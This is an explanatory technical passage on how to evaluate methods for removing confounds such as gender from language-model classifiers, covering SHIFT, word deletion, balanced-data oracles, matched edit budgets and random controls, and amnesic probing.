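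After removing first names, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the remaining gender words to test their three occupation classifiers. The swap changed 5.5 percent of predictions for a classifier that records which words occur, 12.2 percent for one that averages word vectors, and 4.6 percent for a recurrent neural network. The classifier that averages word vectors is closest in design to the probe on averaged activations in the SHIFT experiment.

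### Training a new classifier or keeping the old one

Running the existing classifier on altered inputs tests the model under study itself and shows how much its decisions depend on the listed carriers. However, its weights were fitted to inputs that contained the confound. Suppose a probe gives "she" a large score towards "nurse", "he" a large score towards "professor", and the clinical and academic words small scores. Without the pronouns, only those small scores and the probe's constant term determine the prediction, and a constant that hardly mattered before may now push most biographies into one class. SHIFT without retraining seems to have had the same problem on Gemma-2-2B.

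Training a new classifier on the altered biased set avoids this problem. Its performance estimates how well a classifier could have learned the task from the same labels if the listed carriers had never been there. It is less informative about the old classifier, which may have been using quite different evidence. The best comparison for an edit without retraining is the unchanged model on altered inputs. If the edit is followed by retraining, the best comparison is a new classifier trained on the altered set.

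The balanced-data oracle is trained on inputs that still contain the whole confound, but using the confound doesn't help because it isn't correlated with the training labels. Training the oracle requires examples that conflict with the original correlation, such as male nurses when the confound is gender, whereas deletion requires only a list of the input features that carry the confound. But if that list misses some trace of gender, a model trained on the biased set can still use it to predict the labels, which balancing the data prevents.

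An experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 120 million parameters, to predict occupation from the original biographies, from scrubbed ones, and from a subsample with as many men as women in each occupation. The gap correlation below is the correlation, across occupations, between the gap in true positive rates and the percentage of women. The second column of figures shows how easily a probe learns gender from the network's output vector. For the last column, they froze the language model and refitted only the final layer on the original biographies.

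| Training data | Gap correlation | Ease of reading gender | Gap correlation after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 4.12 | 0.78 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 0.32 | 3.57 | 0.70 |

Scrubbing made gender much harder to read from the network but barely changed the gap correlation. Balancing did nearly the opposite, and most of its benefit disappeared when the final layer was retrained on the original data. So whether an internal edit "matches the oracle" can depend on which oracle and measurement the evaluator picks. The balancing method also matters. When Orgad and colleagues duplicated biographies of the rarer gender instead of dropping some from the more common one, the gap correlation was 0.73 and gender became easier to read (8.52).

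The evaluator should delete the carriers from the test inputs as well as the training inputs, because a classifier trained without the word "she" may still respond to it. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave intact biographies to a network trained on scrubbed ones, it put much more attention on "she" than a network trained with the word did. They attribute this to the word vectors, which can give a network information about words absent from its training data.

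### Deletion against SHIFT on the biography task

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tests deletion on the same biased set and language model, Pythia-70M, that Marks, Rager and colleagues used for SHIFT. The experimenters deleted the gendered words, averaged the activations over all remaining tokens, and trained a new probe on the biased set. They also repeated SHIFT with only some of its 55 latents. Of the 55, ten belong to the autoencoder for the embeddings and the rest are spread over the later layers.

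| Procedure | Layer the probe reads | New probe? | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting gendered words | 1 | Yes | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Deleting gendered words | 4 | Yes | 86.5 | not given |
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 4 | No | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, 10 embedding latents | 4 | No | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT, 45 other latents | 4 | No | 84 | 58.5 |

The claim that deletion does as well as SHIFT is based on the top row, where the deletion probe read layer 1. SHIFT's probe read layer 4. With retraining, SHIFT reached 93.1 percent, and 89.0 percent in the worst group, almost the same as the top row. At layer 4, deletion reached only 86.5 percent, 6.6 points below retrained SHIFT. Retrained SHIFT is the fair comparison because the deletion probe was also new.

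Someone who just wants a classifier that ignores gender can read whichever layer works best, and deletion then takes far less work than training autoencoders and inspecting latents. But checking whether an edit removed gender from a particular set of activations requires a reference that uses the same layer and type of probe. The post gives no result for SHIFT with a probe at layer 1, where deletion did best, so the two methods can't be compared like for like at that layer.

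The post doesn't explain the drop at layer 4. Perhaps the deeper layers process sentences with missing subjects poorly, or perhaps they build a stronger gender signal from the remaining first names and words like "mother". An evaluator could find out by training a balanced-data oracle on the deleted text at layer 4. If the oracle also reached only about 86 percent, the altered text would be the cause. If it stayed near the 93 percent that Marks and colleagues measured on intact text, the remaining gender cues would be the likelier explanation.

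A method can also beat its reference point. Retrained SHIFT beat deletion at layer 4, so if deletion served as the oracle there, SHIFT's recovered fraction would be well above 1. Deletion can itself beat the balanced-data oracle. On the embeddings of a different language model, a probe trained on the biased set without gendered words reached 92.7 percent, while the balanced-data oracle reached 89. This result comes from a single random seed, but it is plausible, because the oracle has to learn to give "she" no weight from a limited number of examples, whereas deleting the word guarantees that it has no weight.

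That last experiment used only embeddings, so its classifier barely needed a language model. Let w be the probe's weights, b its constant term, and e(t) the embedding of token t. For a biography of T tokens, the probe's score is

b + (w·e(t₁) + w·e(t₂) + … + w·e(t_T))/T.

Each word contributes a fixed amount, w·e(t), regardless of the words around it. Deleting g gendered words removes their terms from the sum and divides the rest by T − g instead of T. In a 72-token biography with six gendered words, this makes the remaining evidence about 9 percent stronger. Setting the gendered words' contributions to zero inside the network would leave the same sum, divided by 72, so editing the network and editing the text are nearly the same operation at this depth.

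### Which latents did the work

The similarity between the two operations helps explain why ablating ten embedding latents was nearly enough. Once an ablation has removed gender from the embeddings, every later layer works from vectors in which "she" and "he" are more alike. Ablating the ten latents alone raised profession accuracy from about 62 percent to 85.6 percent, most of the way to the 88.5 percent reached by ablating all 55.

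However, ablating the other 45 latents alone raised average accuracy to 84 percent, so the two sets largely duplicate each other on that measure. They differ in the worst group, where accuracy is 72.3 percent with the embedding latents ablated but only 58.5 percent with the other 45 ablated. The three better groups average 90.0 and 92.5 percent, respectively. Some of the pronouns' influence evidently gets past the later ablations and hurts one group in particular.

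Karvonen and colleagues had run a similar comparison on the professor/nurse task with Pythia-70M. They used standard autoencoders except in the last row, which uses a TopK autoencoder that keeps only the k most active latents for each token and sets all others to zero. The figures are profession accuracy in percent.

| Where the ablation acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 59 |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88 |
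| Embeddings only | 86 |
| Layers 0–4 | 84 |
| Layers 3–4 | 81 |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79 |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, one TopK autoencoder | 90 |

With standard autoencoders, later ablations worked less well, which fits the idea that the words themselves are the easiest place to intervene. But in the last row, one TopK autoencoder at layer 4, where the model had already processed the pronouns, did better than all the standard ones together. So an edit doesn't have to act on the embeddings to work, and some of the weakness of the later ablations probably came from the autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues trained a whole suite of autoencoders, and if this was the best of them on the task, 90 percent slightly overstates how well the method typically works.

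A latent's location is also weak evidence of what it represents. A latent in layer 3, for example, can respond only to the word "her". The 84 percent achieved without the embedding latents shows that SHIFT can work without touching the embeddings, but not that it removed a more general concept of gender.

### Is the task too easy?

The experimenters conclude that the biography task is too simple to validate SHIFT, since an autoencoder whose latents detected only particular words would do well on it. They stress that this isn't evidence against the method. They want tests on concepts that a model has to compute, such as removing flattery from a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) or improving a classifier that detects deception. In such tests, SHIFT would have to beat word deletion and ordinary probes, preferably by enough to justify training autoencoders.

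The commenter who earlier distinguished two kinds of test agrees with the criticism. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. So although a defender of SHIFT might argue that word deletion will obviously fail on other tasks and that nothing suggests SHIFT will, the commenter doubts the second claim. In the commenter's view, the results without embedding latents and those on Gemma-2-2B are only very weak evidence that SHIFT works more widely. The commenter suggests comparing SHIFT with word deletion on other tasks, perhaps the Amazon reviews, whose sentiment is hard to delete.

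The same commenter's earlier point was that SHIFT can expose a confound nobody knew to delete. To test this, an evaluator would have to give the inspector a model with an undisclosed confound and record whether the inspector finds it.

A second commenter objects to debiasing altogether, arguing that data that reflect reality aren't biased, and that a model that can't represent a true correlation becomes less predictable and worse at recognising the problem behind it. The objection doesn't fit this experiment, because the experimenters left male nurses and female professors out of the biased set. It is stronger against permanently editing a model that people use for many purposes. Deleting gender from the input has an advantage here, because it hides gender from one classifier without changing what the language model has learned about gender.

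### Proxies that survive deletion

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much information about gender remains in scrubbed biographies. They took the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, drew 1,000 for each combination of occupation and gender, and trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. The classifier that records which words occur was right 65.5 percent of the time and the recurrent network 68.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test set was balanced by occupation, so the classifiers couldn't have reached these figures just by inferring a person's job and guessing their gender from it.

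For the recurrent network, the words most informative about gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, in every occupation, a network trained to classify occupations from scrubbed biographies put more attention on "women" than one trained on the originals. Deleting the obvious cues had made the network rely more on weaker ones. Across the three types of classifier, scrubbing lowered the gap correlation only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

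Deleting more words helps only up to a point. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in the vocabulary by its frequency and its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words isn't feasible. It wouldn't always be desirable either. They suggest men and women may specialise differently within an occupation. If more women than men work in maternity wards, "maternity" predicts gender, but it is also fair evidence that someone is a nurse.

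On the professor/nurse task, proxies seem to do limited harm, at least at layer 1, where worst-group accuracy after deletion was 89.2 percent. The professional vocabulary is a much stronger signal than the remaining hints of gender. Proxies are more dangerous when the intended signal is weak, because a classifier trained on a perfectly biased set tends to learn whatever is easiest to detect. An internal edit may then beat deletion, since a latent that responds to many female-related words could cover "mother" and "née" even if the evaluator hadn't thought to delete them.

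### Unfamiliar inputs

Deletion can also lower accuracy merely because the altered inputs differ from those the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be using ResNet-50, an image network that classifies ordinary ImageNet photographs with 76.68 percent accuracy. Replacing a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour value reduced the existing network's accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

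Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which it is known which features are informative. Only four of its sixteen features carry information about the label, but nearly all share a common source of noise. When they removed the twelve uninformative features from the inputs of an already trained linear model, accuracy dropped quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held up until they began removing the informative features. The first model was probably using the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise. A model's accuracy can thus depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. The same could be true of a confound, and removing it from the input without retraining would then exaggerate how much the model used it as evidence.

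Retraining has its own problems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one whose behaviour they wanted to explain, and they trained five networks for each condition because results vary between runs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a critique last updated for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores from this kind of test and recommends more caution in using them to rank methods.

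The model's architecture also matters. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of photographs with black squares and found that ResNet-50 often responded to the pattern of squares, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle". Its answers changed quickly even when the squares covered the least important regions first. Once the squares hid a quarter of the image, most of its predictions had little to do with the image's content.

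They compared this with a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches, each marked with its position. With the transformer, they could leave out the unwanted patches instead of painting over them. It mostly kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even after losing large parts of the image. Retraining with half the patches missing helped ResNet-50 a lot but made almost no difference to the transformer. For Waterbirds, this suggests that painting every background grey is a poor test of an existing convolutional network such as ResNet-50, but that dropping the background patches may be a reasonable test of a transformer.

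Text falls somewhere in between. Removing a word leaves no black square, but it leaves broken sentences such as "graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998", and language models learn mostly from complete ones. These breaks may have little effect on a probe that averages over tokens at a shallow layer. They might affect deeper layers more, which is one possible reason for the poor result at layer 4.

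One control is to delete the same number of neutral words, such as "the" and "of", from a second copy of the biographies. If the balanced-data oracle loses as much accuracy on this copy as on the one without gendered words, the broken sentences are enough to explain the loss. Another check is to replace "she" and "he" with "they", which hides gender but keeps the sentence's subject.

### When removal itself costs accuracy

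Deleting a spurious feature can make a classifier less accurate even when the deletion is perfect, with no proxies left behind and no strange inputs created. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. It was already known that accuracy can fall if the non-spurious features are too noisy to predict the label on their own, or if the removal corrupts them. Khani and Liang show that it can fall even when neither is true.

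Their smallest example has two wanted features, z₁ and z₂, and a label y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for a fixed number α, so s adds no information beyond z₁ and z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example exactly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in simple models.

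Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and nothing on z₂. With s available, it can split the work and put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

z₂ never varies in the training data, but s gives the model a weight of α on that feature. The correct weight is 2 and the model without s uses 0, so deleting s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, when z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4. If α is 3, the model with s predicts 5 and the model without it predicts 2. If α is −2, the model with s predicts 0, so deleting s is better, but the training data can't be used to distinguish this case from the first.

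Khani and Liang show that a model that uses the spurious feature can have lower error than one that doesn't, even when the data are balanced so that the label and the spurious feature are independent in both training and test data.

They also trained small neural networks on real data. One task was to tell whether a person in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The network received the earrings label as a separate input. Removing the feature meant withholding only this label, so any earrings were still visible in the photograph. The network was trained on 1,000 labelled examples. The figures are in percent.

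| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick, no earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All photographs | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the confound lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised the worst group's accuracy by almost 26 points. If the four groups are weighted equally, as in a balanced set, average accuracy rises from 73.3 to 77.6. The drop that Khani and Liang report therefore applies to data like the training data, and part of it is accuracy that the confound had been supplying. An evaluator who uses a balanced test set may not see the drop at all. In another of their experiments, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

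Removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. In a second small example from Khani and Liang, two spurious features and one wanted feature all equal 1 in the only training example, and the label is 2. Training puts a weight of 2/3 on each feature. Training without one of the spurious features raises the weight on the other to 1. On CelebA, withholding hair colour while keeping the earrings label lowered accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0 to 33.3 percent. The shift of attention to "women" in the scrubbed biographies may have a similar cause.

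A model trained without the confound can sometimes regain overall accuracy without having the confound restored to its input. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trained a model without that feature on both those labels and the true ones. On the handwritten digits, this raised overall accuracy from 92.1 to 92.7 percent, matching the model that used the spurious feature. But accuracy on the group where the confound misleads fell from 64.1 to 56.7 percent, probably because the added labels reflected some of the first model's bias. Plain deletion was therefore the better reference for evaluating performance on the worst group.

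Deletion can also remove information needed to determine the correct answer. Khani and Liang tested a toxic-comment classifier after replacing identity words, such as "gay" or "black", with a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 percent. Their error analysis found comments that are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so no classifier could judge them reliably without the missing word. They also found biased labels, including a "toxic" label on a comment that merely called someone gay. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore agreement with biased labels, which a good removal method should lose.

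### Where deletion is easy and where it is impossible

Deletion works best when the confound is a separate sentence. For example, a user might add "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question for a language model, or the prompt might contain a hint that points to one of the options. The evaluator can delete that sentence and ask again. The remaining text is an ordinary question, so the input is still familiar to the model and the model needs no retraining.

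In this setting, evaluators can compare the model's answers question by question. Suppose B is the wrong answer to 100 questions, and the model chooses it on 60 of them when the user suggests B and on 15 when the user gives no opinion. An internal edit that removes the influence of opinions should reduce the 60 to about 15 and restore the answers the model gives when it sees no opinion. If the model still chooses B about 15 times but on different questions, the edit has replaced the opinion's influence with some other disturbance. A count well below 15 would also be a bad sign, since the model would then be avoiding whatever the user suggests.

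Here, deleting the sentence that states the user's opinion works almost as well as the best possible edit, and it takes almost no effort. An edit would have to prove useful on prompts that a filter can't clean, such as long conversations where the user's opinion emerges gradually. The evaluator can develop an edit on prompts with a removable sentence and then test it on prompts where the opinion is only implied. The second test will need a different reference, because there is no sentence to delete.

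At the opposite extreme, the confound is stylistic. The 2025 post gives the example of separating what a person wants from what merely looks good to them. An answer can look good because of its confidence, length, politeness or layout, and no list of words covers these. Having another language model rewrite every answer in a flat style would remove some of them, but it might also drop a caveat or correct a mistake, and the comparison would then reflect changes in content as well as style.

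In such cases, the balanced-data oracle becomes the main reference, if the evaluator can collect enough examples in which style and quality disagree, such as polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones. Partial deletion is still useful as a minimum standard. The evaluator can remove the 10, 100 and 1,000 words that best predict the confound and, at each level, train one new classifier to detect the confound and another to perform the task, recording how well each does. Using several levels matters because a model can rely on the remaining copies of a cue when others are removed. In the artificial dataset of Hooker and colleagues, accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is gone, so testing a single level could miss when the cue disappears.

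## Giving every method the same edit budget

An edit can reduce reliance on a confound merely because it changes a lot. Suppose 200 latents carry equal shares of a model's gender information. Method A ablates 20 latents, all of which carry gender, so it removes 10 percent of that information. Method B ablates 300 latents, of which 100 carry gender, so it removes half of the information but also ablates 200 unrelated latents. Method B scores better on a test that measures only reliance on gender.

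An edit that ablates everything makes the probe give every biography the same answer, so gender accuracy is 50 percent, the ideal score. Profession accuracy would reveal that edit but could easily miss moderate damage, because the probe only has to tell professors from nurses and a typical biography contains many words that help it do so. A fair comparison therefore holds the size of the edit constant, which requires a way to measure size.

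### Measuring the size of an edit

The simplest measure is the number of units edited. It works for comparing two ways of selecting the same kind of unit from the same places, such as choosing latents from one autoencoder by hand or by an automatic ranking. Even then, a latent that responds to "the" affects far more tokens than one that responds to "midwife". The number means little when comparing different kinds of unit, because there is no reason to expect a neuron and a latent to represent equal amounts of a model.

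Measuring the edit as a share of the available units adjusts for width. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 neurons at each site and Pythia-70M has 512, so someone who runs the same method on both might ablate 1 percent of the neurons at each site instead of 20 neurons. The share can mislead for autoencoders because the researcher chooses the width of the dictionary. Doubling the width might add only latents that never activate, which would halve the share without changing the edit.

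Rank is the natural measure of edit size for methods that erase linear subspaces. Erasing k random directions from a d-dimensional space removes, on average, k/d of an activation vector's squared length. Directions fitted to data can remove far more, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Rank is also a poor measure for latents, because ablating a latent changes activations only at the tokens where it is active, while erasing a direction changes every activation vector with a component along it.

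An evaluator can compare edits to different kinds of unit at the same site by measuring the length of the vector each edit removes. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives the smallest change that sets a concept's activation to zero. If h is the activation vector and v·h is the concept's activation, this change is the same projection as in linear erasure and has length |v·h|/‖v‖. Many autoencoders instead compute a latent's activation as max(0, v·h + b), so no change is needed if v·h + b is already zero or below. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, every output direction has length 1, so ablating one latent removes a vector whose length equals the latent's activation.

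For any edit that turns an activation vector x into x′, a usable budget is the average of ‖x′ − x‖² over tokens, divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean of x. This measure doesn't account for direction, and later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction but be unaffected by a large change in another.

Finally, the evaluator can compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. The usual statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

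D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of output t before and after. This also works for methods that retrain the model's weights and so have no units to count. However, a perfect removal must change the outputs wherever the model relied on the confound, and matching the total divergence would treat that wanted change as a cost. Measuring the divergence only on texts without the confound avoids this, though the result is then closer to a measure of damage than of size.

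### 55 latents against 55 neurons

Marks and colleagues ablated 55 latents in SHIFT and in the feature skyline, and 55 neurons in the neuron skyline, which did much worse. The counts match, but 55 is a much larger fraction of the available neurons than of the available latents. The probe reads the end of layer 4, so an edit can act on the embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of layers 0 to 4. Each of these 16 sites has 512 neurons, and its autoencoder has 64 times as many latents.

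| | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units ablated | 55 | 55 |
| Units available | 524,288 | 8,192 |
| Share ablated | 0.01% | 0.67% |
| Units active on an average token | about 1,550 | nearly all |
| Value after ablation | zero | the unit's mean |
| Balanced labels used for selection | no (SHIFT), yes (feature skyline) | yes |

As a share of the pool, the neuron skyline had 64 times the budget, but this wasn't necessarily an advantage, because the larger pool of latents offers more choice. For example, suppose a site has 512 dimensions and a gender direction that bears no special relation to the neurons. Erasing 55 random directions would remove 55/512, or 11 percent, of the gender direction's squared length on average. Erasing the 55 neurons that best align with it would remove about 46 percent, while erasing the best-aligned 55 of 32,768 random directions would remove about 59 percent.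 The larger pool therefore favours the latents, apart from anything the autoencoder has learned.

Matching the count probably favours the latents too. The number 55 came from SHIFT's own inspection of latents, so it may not suit neurons. On another task, choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few latents, but needed hundreds of neurons for the same effect. If gender is similarly spread across many neurons, 55 are too few. This evidence is indirect, and a larger budget might not have been enough. On Gemma-2-2B, the neuron skyline did worse than no edit, which suggests that the neurons were also poorly chosen.

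The effect of the ablation type is harder to judge. Zero is the normal value for a latent but may be unusual for a neuron, so setting the neurons to their means was the gentler choice. At the layer the probe reads, setting a unit to zero lowers the probe's score by (w·v)f̄, and setting it to its mean lowers the score by (w·v)(f̄ − μ), where w is the probe's weights, v is the unit's direction, f̄ is the unit's average activation over one biography, and μ is its average over the dataset. The two differ by (w·v)μ, which is the same for every biography, so refitting the probe's constant term would make them equivalent. Without refitting, zero-ablation can push many biographies towards one class. The difference slightly favours the neurons at this layer, but the published figures don't show whether it favours the neurons or the latents at earlier layers.

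The neuron skyline has an advantage over SHIFT because it used balanced labels and SHIFT didn't. Comparing the two skylines is a better test of neurons against latents, since both used the labels. However, the feature skyline was limited to the 67 latents that the search had already found. It ablated 55 of them, and any two sets of 55 from 67 share at least 43 latents. SHIFT and the feature skyline were therefore bound to make largely the same edit, so their equal profession accuracy is weak evidence that human judgement was about as good as balanced labels.

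The experiment shows that 55 latents can beat 55 neurons chosen with more information, but it can't show how many neurons it would take to match the latents, or what ablating that many neurons would damage.

### Choosing the number of units

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the biography experiment with specialized sparse autoencoders. These are ordinary autoencoders trained further on text related to the task, here 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies. They varied the number of ablated latents from 1 to 200 instead of fixing it, ranking the latents by their effect on gender accuracy on the balanced set. They kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a tuning split. They report a worst-group accuracy of 76.0 percent with ordinary autoencoders and 88.5 percent with specialized ones, before any retraining of the probe.

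The two figures may not come from the same procedure. Muhamed and colleagues describe their neuron skyline as another sweep from 1 to 200, yet its three scores are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with 55 neurons. Their scores for ordinary autoencoders are also identical to those of the original SHIFT, in which a person chose the latents. The simplest explanation is that these rows repeat the published results. If so, the 12.5-point gain combines the effects of better autoencoders with those of a label-based ranking and a sweep, neither of which the original SHIFT had.

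Another comparison in their study does not repeat a published one. They cut each ordinary autoencoder down to its first 4,096 latents, an eighth of the total, and worst-group accuracy was 48.6 percent. Training these smaller autoencoders further on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8 percent. This is better evidence for specialization, although further training on any text might have partly repaired autoencoders that had just lost most of their latents.

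Choosing the number of units on the test data would be worse than choosing it on a development set. The size of the edit would then depend on the test labels, which gives the method extra budget that its unit count doesn't reflect. *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (Shi and Zhao, 2026) happens to show how much this can matter in feature selection, the task of deciding which columns of a data table a model should use. It proposes a method called MinPI, which marks a feature as harmful if adding it to some set of other features pulls a retrained model's score below a required fraction α of the full model's score.

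In one run on Madelon, a dataset with mostly irrelevant features, Shi and Zhao tried four values of α, which removed between 24 and 56 percent of the features. The changes in AUC on held-out data, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, ranged from −0.0054 to +0.0227. They had fixed α at 0.95 in advance for their main results, and in this run that value changed AUC by −0.0003. If they had picked the best of the four values on the same held-out data, they would have reported a gain of 0.0227 instead of almost no change.

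Sweeping over 200 edit sizes gives a method more chances to score well by luck, though fewer than 200 unrelated settings would, because ablating 56 latents is nearly the same edit as ablating 55. If one method gets a sweep, every method should get one, with the same number of candidate sizes, the same tuning split and the same labels.

### A matched random control

Matching the budget makes two methods comparable with each other. The matched random control, which tests one method's selection by itself, takes five steps.

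1. Apply the method's edit and record its score, such as worst-group accuracy.
2. For each edited unit, record its site, how often it is active and how strongly, using the same unlabelled texts throughout.
3. Replace each unit with a random one from the same site that has a similar frequency and strength, without repeats. The pool should include the method's own units, so that its selection is one of the possible draws.
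4. Apply the same type of ablation to the replacements. If the method retrains the probe, retrain it here too, with the same settings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 R times and calculate

p = (1 + number of random draws that score at least as well) / (1 + R).

If the method's selection is no better than a random draw, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 scores (its own and those of R random draws), ignoring ties. If two of 99 random draws do at least as well as the method, it ranks third of 100, and p, the chance of ranking third or better, is 3/100. Adding 1 to both the number of draws that do at least as well and the total number of draws includes the method's own edit and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. With a single draw, p can't fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

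The p-value doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so the evaluator should also report the median and range of the random scores. If the evaluator chose the method's unit count with a sweep, they should also run a sweep for each random draw and pick its best count by the same rule.

Matching on frequency is particularly important for latents. In the running example, only about 1,550 of the 524,288 latents are active on an average token, so a uniform random draw of 55 contains about 0.16 active latents per token and leaves at least five in six tokens unchanged. Matching on site matters too, because about half of the active latents are in the attention outputs, where their average activation is about 0.07, compared with about 0.27 in the residual stream. A uniform draw would be easy to beat because it would mostly make small, rare changes.

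Which part of a method a random control tests depends on the pool of latents it draws from. Drawing from all the latents tests SHIFT's automatic search and its human inspection together. To test the inspection alone, the evaluator can draw 55 latents at random from the 67 that the search found. On average, this would ablate about 10 of the 12 latents that Marks and colleagues kept as relevant to the profession. If ablating the random set worked as well as SHIFT, the inspection would have contributed nothing to the score.

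### Amnesic probing

This kind of control comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues' *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical properties such as part of speech. They erased each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its directions until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

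Erasing any directions may hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also erased random directions, matching the number they had erased for each property. They counted a property as used by BERT only if erasing it did more harm than the random erasure. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent. Accuracy before erasure was about 94% because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property erased | Directions | After random erasure | After targeted erasure |
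|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The random column shows how damage grows with the number of dimensions removed, regardless of what they encode. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing a random third of them lowers accuracy by less than 5 points. Removing three quarters lowers it by about 38, and removing nearly all of them lowers it by about 82. Targeted erasure of grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, and removing as many random directions would have caused nearly all of that loss. For coarse parts of speech, random directions account for less than 5 of the 32 points lost.

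As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model explicit labels for the erased property and retrained its final part. Accuracy recovered completely, to 97.26 percent, for coarse parts of speech, but only to 73.78 percent for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations also removed much other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and added two newer erasure methods. Mean projection erases one direction per class, which is the difference between the average activation in that class and the average in all the others. LEACE also needs few directions, and it provably removes all the information that a linear probe could use.

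| Property | Method | Directions | After random erasure | After targeted erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 4.67 | 8.74 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 93.98 | 79.49 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 93.71 | 86.82 |
| Parts of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 4.86 | 14.60 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 93.85 | 65.39 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 94.01 | 70.96 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 90.21 | 72.95 |
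| | Mean projection | 12 | 94.05 | 86.87 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 93.95 | 90.18 |

INLP failed the random control on two of the three properties. For fine-grained parts of speech, this reverses the original result, probably because the new run needed to remove 765 directions instead of 585. Removing 585 random directions leaves 183 dimensions, but removing 765 leaves only three.

For grammatical relations, INLP used 779 directions, more than BERT has dimensions. A random set of that size spans the whole space, so the random control erased everything. The targeted erasure still allowed 8.74 percent accuracy, so its directions must have overlapped and left part of the space intact. The control therefore had a higher rank than the targeted erasure, even though both used the same number of directions.

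Mean projection and LEACE passed easily, but their control was weak. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 lowers the score by less than half a point, partly because a random direction captures only an average amount of the variation in the activations, while differences between class averages probably capture more. A stricter control would draw random directions that follow the covariance of the activations, or fit the erasure to shuffled property labels.

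### Random autoencoders

Ablating random latents tests the selection of latents but not the autoencoder. To test that too, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values. The frozen-decoder version kept the latents' output directions fixed, and the frozen-encoder version kept the directions that determine when each latent activates fixed. The soft-frozen version let the output directions move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

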